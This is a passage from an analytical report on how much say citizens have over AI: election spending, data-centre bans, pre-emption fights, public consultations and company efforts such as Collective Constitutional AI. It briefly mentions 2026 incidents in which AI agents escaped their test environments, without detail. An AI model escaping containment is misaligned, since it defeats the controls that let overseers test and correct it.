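The two networks then mostly withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Brockman also backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Both retreats suggest that public hostility made the industry's open support less useful.

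The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1 in the local votes, though the group was involved in the fight, so its figure deserves caution. The evidence is firmer in Oregon, Ohio, where opponents of the limits spent more than $300,000 and 61% of voters still approved a ban. Spending seems to have had very little effect when people voted directly on a building near them.

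Campaign money may buy more in Congress, where anyone who wants no law benefits from deadlock. Leading the Future's spokesman hinted at this after the election when he reminded reformers that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes" in the Senate. But donors can't be sure that the politicians they support will take their side. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

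### Does stopping a building slow AI?

Rejecting a data centre slows AI only if the company would otherwise have built it, if the company can't soon find another site, and if the data centre would have been used for frontier AI. Each of these conditions is uncertain.

Many proposed projects are never built. The utility AEP Ohio expected 30 gigawatts of demand from large new customers, but cut its forecast to 13 gigawatts after it introduced a tariff that made them pay the costs they add. The drop suggests that developers had been asking for power they might never use. Voting down a speculative project may therefore stop something that would never have been built.

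Serious developers can often go elsewhere. Analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute. After the election, Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing", though nobody can yet build a 1,000-megawatt data centre there. Moving abroad also has political risks. Days after the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

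Power shortages make it harder for developers to move. Companies have asked to connect about 200 gigawatts of large new loads to the Texas grid, whose record peak demand is 85.5 gigawatts. Rob Gramlich, a consultant on power markets, said there was "literally no way" to supply them all. In such a state, a site with a grid connection and willing neighbours is valuable, and losing one could delay a developer by years. National Law Review reports that finished data centres and fully approved sites are already becoming more valuable because local limits slow the building of new capacity.

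That benefits companies that already own data centres, since they face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Voters trying to resist the largest technology companies could therefore strengthen some of them against newcomers.

But a shortage of electricity also weakens local bans. If power is the main limit, refusing one project may free electricity for another on the same grid, so a city's ban would change where AI runs more than how much of it there is. Moratoria across several large states would have more effect, because companies would have fewer places with spare power to move to.

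Data centres also do many things besides running frontier AI, such as streaming television and hosting social media. A limit of 25 megawatts blocks the giant campuses and spares most ordinary facilities, but it doesn't distinguish between a campus that trains new models and one that stores photographs. The local bans could slow AI a little, at least for a while, but none of them affects what companies build AI to do.

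### After the election

Since November 3, the winners have mostly made announcements. Hinojosa, Bottoms, Acton and the new Congress don't take office until January 2027. Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, said the Democratic majority in the House must prioritize protecting Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests". Those subpoenas could force companies to produce documents but not to change their plans.

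Amazon, which had proposed a $2 billion data centre in Sunbury, said it was disappointed by the city's ban, while Prologis kept its plans for Trenton. On election day, Urbana's council put off a decision on Thor's $50 million offer for the third time. Across Ohio, projects that already have permits or are under construction will probably go ahead largely as planned, according to WVXU.

Owens' group, Conserve Ohio, is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban large data centres throughout Ohio. Voters in three other states were due to decide more local measures in December. In Clarksville, Arkansas, they were to decide on December 1 whether to uphold up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, after residents gathered 425 signatures against each of the two bond ordinances. That vote was only about the financing, so a majority against the bonds would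 not by itself stop the company from building.

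## Do governments act on public wishes about AI between elections?

The winners of the November elections will make most of their decisions about AI when no election is near. Companies can lobby them throughout their terms, but voters may have to wait years for a chance to remove them. Political scientists have tried to measure how much public opinion affects such decisions, and their best-known result is discouraging.

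### Do only the rich get what they want?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 possible changes in national policy that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they compared support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years. After allowing for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, they concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

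Bashir (2015) points out in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that Gilens and Page are making a claim about causes. They argue that the middle class gets its way only when it happens to agree with more powerful people, which they call "democracy by coincidence". They don't argue that policy mostly matches what the rich want and the middle class opposes.

Such agreement is very common. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases. In the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle class 87 times. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted, with the government making 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle class favoured. Most proposals of both kinds failed, because blocking a change in the American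 system is much easier than passing one.

A newer criticism concerns how Gilens, in earlier work, tried to separate the groups. He studied only policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this step can hide a group's influence. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), a reader offered an example in which the government gives the poor and the rich equal weight, so a policy's chance of adoption is the average of their support.

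| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, more support from the poor goes with a better chance of passing. But if an analyst keeps only B and C, where the groups disagree, the poor's support rises from 30% to 70% while the chance of passing stays at 50%, so neither group seems to have any influence. In the real data, only the poor looked powerless, because policies with more support from the rich than from the poor tended to pass more often.

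The 2014 study used all the policies, but Enns finds that this kind of analysis depends on an estimate of survey error that nobody can make precisely. He doesn't claim to have shown that the poor and the middle class have influence. Middle-class and affluent support correlate at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, so a government that listened only to the affluent would also appear to listen to the middle class. When he compared the public as a whole with interest groups, policy followed public opinion about as closely as it followed the positions of business groups.

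Researchers also disagree about whether coincidence is good enough. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this should not satisfy anyone, since people who get what they want only because someone powerful also wants it will lose once the powerful change their minds.

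None of these data cover the people who own AI companies. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, and Enns says two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. He and Gelman agree that the very rich probably have much more influence than such families, but surveys rarely reach the very rich. For AI, it is therefore more useful to compare the public with the industry on questions where they want different things.

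### The 99–1 vote

The main fight in Washington has been over *pre-emption*, in which a national rule overrides or forbids state rules on the same matter. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler describes the vote as a battle that the AI companies lost. He runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against pre-emption.

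The result seems to have suited the public. In a Gallup survey conducted that spring, before the vote, and published in September, 80% wanted AI rules even if progress slowed. The freeze would have suspended state rules without replacing them with national ones. But Americans aren't especially attached to state rules. In the Annenberg survey, most wanted the federal government to take the lead, so a strict national law that overrode the states might have pleased them just as well.

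The vote is weaker evidence that senators were *following* the public. States that already had AI laws wanted to keep them, and the amendment that removed the freeze came from a Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The margin also exaggerates how much senators agreed. Only one senator voted to keep the freeze, so most of its supporters must have voted to remove it, probably because they could see it would lose. By September Cruz was saying the idea was "not at all dead".

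### Other ways to override the states

Republican leaders looked for other bills to attach the freeze to. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt in November, which also failed. In March 2026, Republican leaders hoped to add pre-emption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*.

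Meanwhile, President Trump tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The technology industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), while attorneys general from 22 states objected. But a president can't repeal a state law, and National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled by May 2026.

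In March the White House sent Congress a plan for a national AI law. It would have let local officials keep deciding where companies may build data centres, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). Voters would therefore have lost the ability to influence AI development through their state governments.

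The industry has a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a debate on December 1 that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that small firms would be least able to afford such conflicts. The Cato Institute adds that a state law passed in Sacramento or Denver can in effect govern AI development for the whole country. If so, people in other states live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote for.

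The association's financial case is weaker. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What the states did

State legislatures kept passing AI laws in 2025, enacting 131 of the 1,134 bills they considered, by CCIA's count. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, imposes similar duties starting January 1, 2027. Illinois has laws on AI in employment and on biometric data such as face scans. Even Republican-controlled Texas now requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they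 are dealing with AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

Lobbying and lawsuits against state AI laws worked in some states and failed in others. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The state rewrote the law before any court had ruled, and the replacement mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Opponents of a state law may not need to win in court if they can persuade the state to change it first.

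Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter evidently did not hurt him with voters, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

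The table compares the main decisions. Gallup's 80% is the best available guide to what the public wanted, because nobody polled most of these decisions separately. AI companies don't always agree on regulation. Anthropic, for instance, has paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules.

| Decision | What industry groups wanted | What happened | Did the public get rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
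| Ten-year freeze on state laws, 2025 | The freeze | The Senate removed it | Yes, state rules survived |
| Executive order against state laws, 2025 | The order | States kept legislating | Yes, in many states |
| Safety laws in California and New York | Light national rules instead | Both states passed them | Yes |
| Connecticut's AI law, 2026 | A veto | The governor signed it | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2026 | xAI wanted a court to block it | The state weakened it | Fewer than before |
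| A national AI safety law | One standard in place of state laws | Congress passed nothing | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Six companies signed | Only promises |

The industry lost most of these fights, which doesn't fit the idea that the public has no influence. But seven decisions are far fewer than 1,779, and these seven are among the best known, so less publicized ones may have gone differently. The public also did best when it only needed Congress to do nothing. The hurdles any national law must clear have kept Congress from pre-empting state laws, but also from passing the national rules that most people say they want.

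### Promises instead of a law

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

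A draft bill from June shows what a binding version might look like. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed that the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to their records and systems. A company that broke the rules could have paid up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI. The freeze would have lasted three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" in December. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it.

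In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed making the bill's requirements a minimum standard, or "floor". If the national law gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within 15. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The timing suggests that the election strengthened supporters of state laws, but Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes.

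The bill's chances are still uncertain. From January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need at least four Republicans to reach 60, and Trump could veto the bill. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, an obstacle that has little to do with the public or the industry. The states will probably act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships, and six more states will be under full Democratic control.

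### Who answers when a government asks?

Governments also invite the public to comment on their plans for AI. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Aaronson and Moreno examined three such consultations, in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They chose these countries partly because the governments had published the comments they received.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
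| Subject | AI models that anyone can download and run | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to respond | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Nine weeks in 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Largest group | 241 individuals | 42 people from universities | 161 individuals |
| What officials did next | Published a report that didn't show how comments had affected it | Published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure | Set up a temporary expert group |

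About one American in a million took part in the US consultation. The notice contained 52 detailed sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before its consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one participant complained that it was hard to find. Australia tried hardest to involve the public, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings.

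Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but that none was responsive. The public was therefore heard in all three countries, which is the weakest kind of say. Calling the American and Colombian governments unresponsive seems fair, although the Colombian ministry told the researchers that it had studied the comments and used the relevant ones. The judgment is rather harsh on Australia, where officials explained which concerns had led them to set up the expert group, though the group only gave advice and stopped work in September 2024.

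Officials may also have good reasons not to do what commenters ask. People who respond to a technical notice are not typical of the public, and many have something to gain. In the American consultation, anonymous participants strongly favoured open models, but support from a few dozen enthusiasts isn't good evidence of what 340 million people want.

A *citizens' assembly* is meant to solve this problem. Its organisers choose people by lot so that they resemble the population, and give them time to hear evidence and deliberate. In 2021 Chile's Senate helped organise a similar exercise, in which a representative group of 514 Chileans discussed policy priorities for three days, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The event used AI to share out speaking time but wasn't about AI policy. An assembly's advice represents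 the public better than public comments do, but the government doesn't have to act on it unless it has agreed to.

In a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Among people who felt they had a say in what their government does, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who didn't feel they had a say. Having a say may build trust, or people who already trust their government may be more likely to believe it listens.

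### Europe and China

The European Union has passed a general AI law, which the US Congress has never done. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to how much harm they could do. The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, are among the strictest and were due to apply from August 2026. Companies asked for more time, and in July 2026 a new law moved the deadlines to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. From December 2026, the new law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse.

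European lawmakers thus acted quickly against a harm that almost nobody defends but delayed duties that would cost many companies money. The duties remain in law, and rules that companies can't yet follow might not protect anyone. But a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in 2026 won't have the protections originally planned under the Act.

It is hard to say whether Europeans wanted the delay. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, yet when asked who should regulate AI, respondents most often chose the companies that develop it. When public opinion is this unsettled, a government has a lot of room to do what it prefers.

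China regulates AI without competitive elections. Its rules on AI services that imitate human conversation and companionship took effect in July 2026. A country can therefore have strict AI laws even if its citizens have little influence, so the number of laws is a poor measure of how much say people have. Chinese officials may still pay attention to what people want, as Enns notes research showing that even authoritarian governments take public opinion into account. But Chinese citizens can't vote out officials who ignore them, and no independent legislature can overrule the government.

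### Countries with no frontier developer

Most people live in countries where nobody builds frontier AI. Colombia, for example, can write a roadmap, but it can't order OpenAI to pause training, so Colombians have almost no influence over how fast AI develops. Their government does have real power over the direction AI takes within the country. It can decide how schools, hospitals and courts use AI, which systems its agencies buy and what companies may sell to Colombians.

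Governments with large markets have more power over AI developers. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell there, and few developers would want to give up so many customers. A company might leave a small country rather than follow its rules. Schruers warned that some services could also leave American states where compliance becomes too difficult. A few small countries, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have another kind of influence because their companies make chips or the machines needed to produce them.

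American decisions can determine who gets AI chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The department also issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting such chips through data centres in other countries. These measures can affect how much computing power a country has, but people there can't vote for the officials who impose them.

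The same problem affects the talks between the United States and China. In September 2026 the American government announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. People everywhere would benefit if a warning kept one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, or if the talks eventually produced limits that both sides could check. But other countries are not part of the talks, and the two governments could agree on terms that suit their own companies. A Colombian who objected could ask her government to complain, but neither the United States nor China would have to respond.

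## Can citizens influence AI companies directly?

A Colombian can't vote in the United States, where OpenAI builds its models, but she may well use ChatGPT, and OpenAI can ask her how ChatGPT should behave. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the public since 2022, and most of their consultations drew more people than the government consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. People can also put pressure on a company that hasn't asked for their opinion by striking, protesting or taking their business elsewhere.

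### A rulebook from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for people to take part in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with a *constitution*, a written set of principles for how they should behave. At the time, one model wrote two responses to each prompt, a second model picked the one that better fitted a principle, and engineers used many thousands of these choices to train the chatbot. Anthropic's staff had compiled the principles, and the experiment tested whether the public could write them instead.

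In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned people's opinions into training rules. They recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who already knew something about generative AI, because others had been confused in trial runs and written off-topic statements. The screening made the answers more useful but excluded the Americans who knew least about AI.

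The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. One removed statement would have kept AI from people with criminal records. Another would have required the AI to report illegal activity, which no change to a constitution could enable the model to do. These were reasonable decisions for a project about how a chatbot answers, but they limited the public to that subject. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic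 should build a more capable model, or how soon.

Next, software sorted the participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike. The researchers gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with it, it scored about 0.77. This rule is stricter than a simple majority. The groups had 708 and 386 members before the researchers cleaned the data. At those sizes, a statement backed by everyone in the larger group and a tenth of the smaller one would have had 68% support overall but a score of only 0.1.

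*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this, because neither group could impose a rule the other disliked. But it does little to protect a small minority spread across both groups. A rule that 5% of each group opposed would still score 0.90, even if it harmed exactly those people.

The scoring also left out the questions on which participants disagreed most. Some wanted AI to put the common good first and others wanted it to put individual liberty first, so neither statement was included. The researchers didn't ask participants how to settle conflicts between the included principles, and left that to the model.

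They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the public's ideas matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on giving balanced information and making AI easy to use for people with disabilities.

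### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Their main results were:

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people | 6 points | 8 points |
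| Harmlessness, as judged by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The points are Elo scores, like those used to rate chess players. A 22-point lead means that people would prefer Anthropic's version about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference and describes the reduction in bias as "clear but small". Both models' answers were closer to the opinions of liberals than to those of conservatives, so consulting a cross-section of Americans hadn't made the model politically balanced.

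The models also behaved differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. That fits the public's preference for objectivity, but the researchers chose their prompts to bring out differences and could not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Until someone can measure this reliably, people who write a rule for a model will have to trust the company on whether it works.

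The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company said it had added a principle from this research, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic chose which of the participants' principles to adopt.

### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document of more than 80 pages in which the company explains its reasoning and asks Claude to use its judgement. The document credits Anthropic's staff with most of the writing. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some of the first-draft text. The acknowledgements also name 16 outside commenters, including a bishop, a priest and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*.

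Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it will probably seek comments on future versions from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. It also hopes outsiders will criticise such documents, but it doesn't propose to consult the public as it did in 2023. Outside experts can spot mistakes that a thousand randomly chosen people would miss, but Anthropic selected them and they don't represent anybody else.

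The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to repeat. That method had people vote on separate statements, which is difficult to do with 80 pages of connected argument that Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude to read. People could still debate the constitution's main priorities. One is that Claude should, for now, put human oversight of AI above its own ethical judgement, and people don't need technical knowledge to have a view on that.

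### Grants, forums and interviews

OpenAI began by paying others to work out how to consult the public. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways to choose rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning teams built tools for group video discussions and for large numbers of people to check AI models. They found that opinions could change from day to day and that polarised groups were hard to bring to agreement, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

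One team found a clause that 85% of its participants supported. According to Rappler, the clause said a chosen policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly as new issues arise". People could easily agree on that because it commits a company to very little.

Landemore, the political theorist who criticised the economists' July statement, advised OpenAI on the programme. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, is harsher, comparing it to market research. The institute points out that the teams could only advise, and that their experiments were not connected to OpenAI's decisions about what to release.

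A later survey had more effect. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behavior it wants from its models. OpenAI says that people mostly agreed with the document and that it made changes where they didn't. But OpenAI also set the agenda, since its researchers wrote the test prompts around principles already in the Model Spec.

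Meta's forums involved more discussion. In 2022, the company and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, each asked more than 1,000 people about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore, the source of these figures, thinks the forums proved that public deliberation can work on a large scale, but she doesn't credit them with changing any of Meta's products.

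In the largest exercise, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to take part over one week in December 2025. Claude also sorted the answers. The most common hope, at 19%, was for help with routine work so that people could concentrate on more valuable tasks. The most common worry, at 27%, was that AI is unreliable, and 22% worried about jobs and the economy. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* says the answers inform how the company builds Claude and have led to further research, such as a study of its effects on users' wellbeing.

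Even this many people can be a poor guide to public opinion, because everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) paid for a survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population, and 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI. Part of the difference from the 22% in the interviews comes from the method, since the survey gave people a list of dangers and the interviewer asked an open question. But even within the survey, people who used AI every day at work were less worried about jobs (54%) than those who never used it (70%).

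In the same survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts. Asked to choose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% included legal liability for AI companies and 27% included slowing AI development for safety. Anthropic commented that companies should not set AI's direction alone. It deserves credit for publishing results so unflattering to its own industry, but publishing them didn't give the respondents any power.

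| Consultation | Who took part | What people discussed | What followed | Strength of their say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | A test model, and one principle added to Claude's rules | Heard, with one small change |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams and their participants | How to consult the public | New tools and advice | Heard |
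| Meta's forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people, then over 1,000 twice | Harassment in virtual reality; chatbots | Results for Meta to consider | Heard |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How its models should behave | Changes to the Model Spec, by OpenAI's account | Changed a decision |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and fears | More research | Heard |

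None of these exercises gave people the power to stop or require anything. They were almost entirely about the direction of AI rather than its pace, and in particular about how a finished chatbot should talk to its users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research came closest to addressing pace with an opinion survey question about slowing AI development.

### Who is "we"?

Landemore wants to go much further. She notes that the July statement mentions society only as something that should benefit, and she asks who the "we" in its title refers to. One could ask the same about Altman's remark that society should decide how capable AI may become, because he didn't explain how society would decide.

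Ideally, she would begin with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. There may not be time for that, so she proposes three tiers, some quicker to start than others.

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into an interim draft of a global constitution within months, and show where regions disagree.
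2. People from around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating. They could correct the reasons the models had given and replace their recommendations.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations might convene, could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

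The first tier depends on the companies because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. Landemore reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users, Meta AI about a billion and Google's Gemini over 900 million. Adding these totals would overcount users because many people use more than one of the services. Billions of people use none of them.

She acknowledges that chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity and that the models aren't neutral. An investigation by The Economist found that many of 25 leading models held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. People would also find it hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all of them.

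Landemore answers the objection that the sample is unfair by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. But in many countries the correction took more than a century, and if AI moves as fast as she fears, the people left out of the first draft may not have that long. Her stronger reply is that the second and third tiers would begin replacing the first draft within a few years.

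A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project suggests that people would accept the first tier only as a starting point. Of the 1,103 respondents in 69 countries, 38% wanted AI to look for common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% would make the common ground it found the basis for new rules. The project recruited respondents online and two thirds were under 35, so older people and people without internet access might be even warier.

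The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She expects countries that refused to take part to face penalties, such as losing access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But other governments would have to agree to impose those penalties, and none has. The plan would let far more people be heard than any company has, but without such an agreement, companies could ignore what they said.

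### Should the public decide?

Some people think the public shouldn't make these decisions, even if someone could organise it. The main argument for letting the public decide is about consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, however good the odds, because the patient bears the risk. AI researchers say their work carries some chance of disaster for everybody, and almost nobody outside the field has agreed to take that chance.

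Taken literally, the principle would stop nearly everything, because any one of eight billion people could refuse. A single refusal would block AI, and would have blocked electricity too. Blocking AI also puts people at risk, such as patients who need a drug it might have helped to find. So the principle only works if people can consent collectively, through a procedure that most of them accept as fair. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to a few companies. But it doesn't show that the procedure must be a global assembly, because laws made by elected representatives are also a form of collective consent.

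The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes a similar view in his paper "Against 'Democratizing AI'". In a passage that the Odyssean Institute quotes, he calls democratising AI "resource intensive" and "morally myopic". He would rather make the government's existing administration more democratic than add more public participation.

Himmelreich's point about resources is strong. People don't have time to sit on a panel for every chatbot, hospital system and hiring tool. A fair vote can also produce an unfair rule, as with the small minority in the Polis experiment. But his alternative requires a public body with authority over AI companies. The United States has no general AI law like the European Union's, so it has much less administration to make more democratic. Himmelreich and Landemore may therefore disagree more about how the public should use its authority over AI than about whether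 it should have that authority.

Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough. The Odyssean Institute lists statements from the Polis experiment such as "AI should be more convenient" and blames the organisers for not telling participants enough about the task or about what language models can't do. It suggests preparing participants better, as citizens' assemblies usually do.

Many of the decisions don't require engineering expertise, which a random group of people would lack even after preparation. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide whether a faster search for cures is worth that risk, because that depends on what people value. The public seems to accept this division of roles, since respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than companies or governments.

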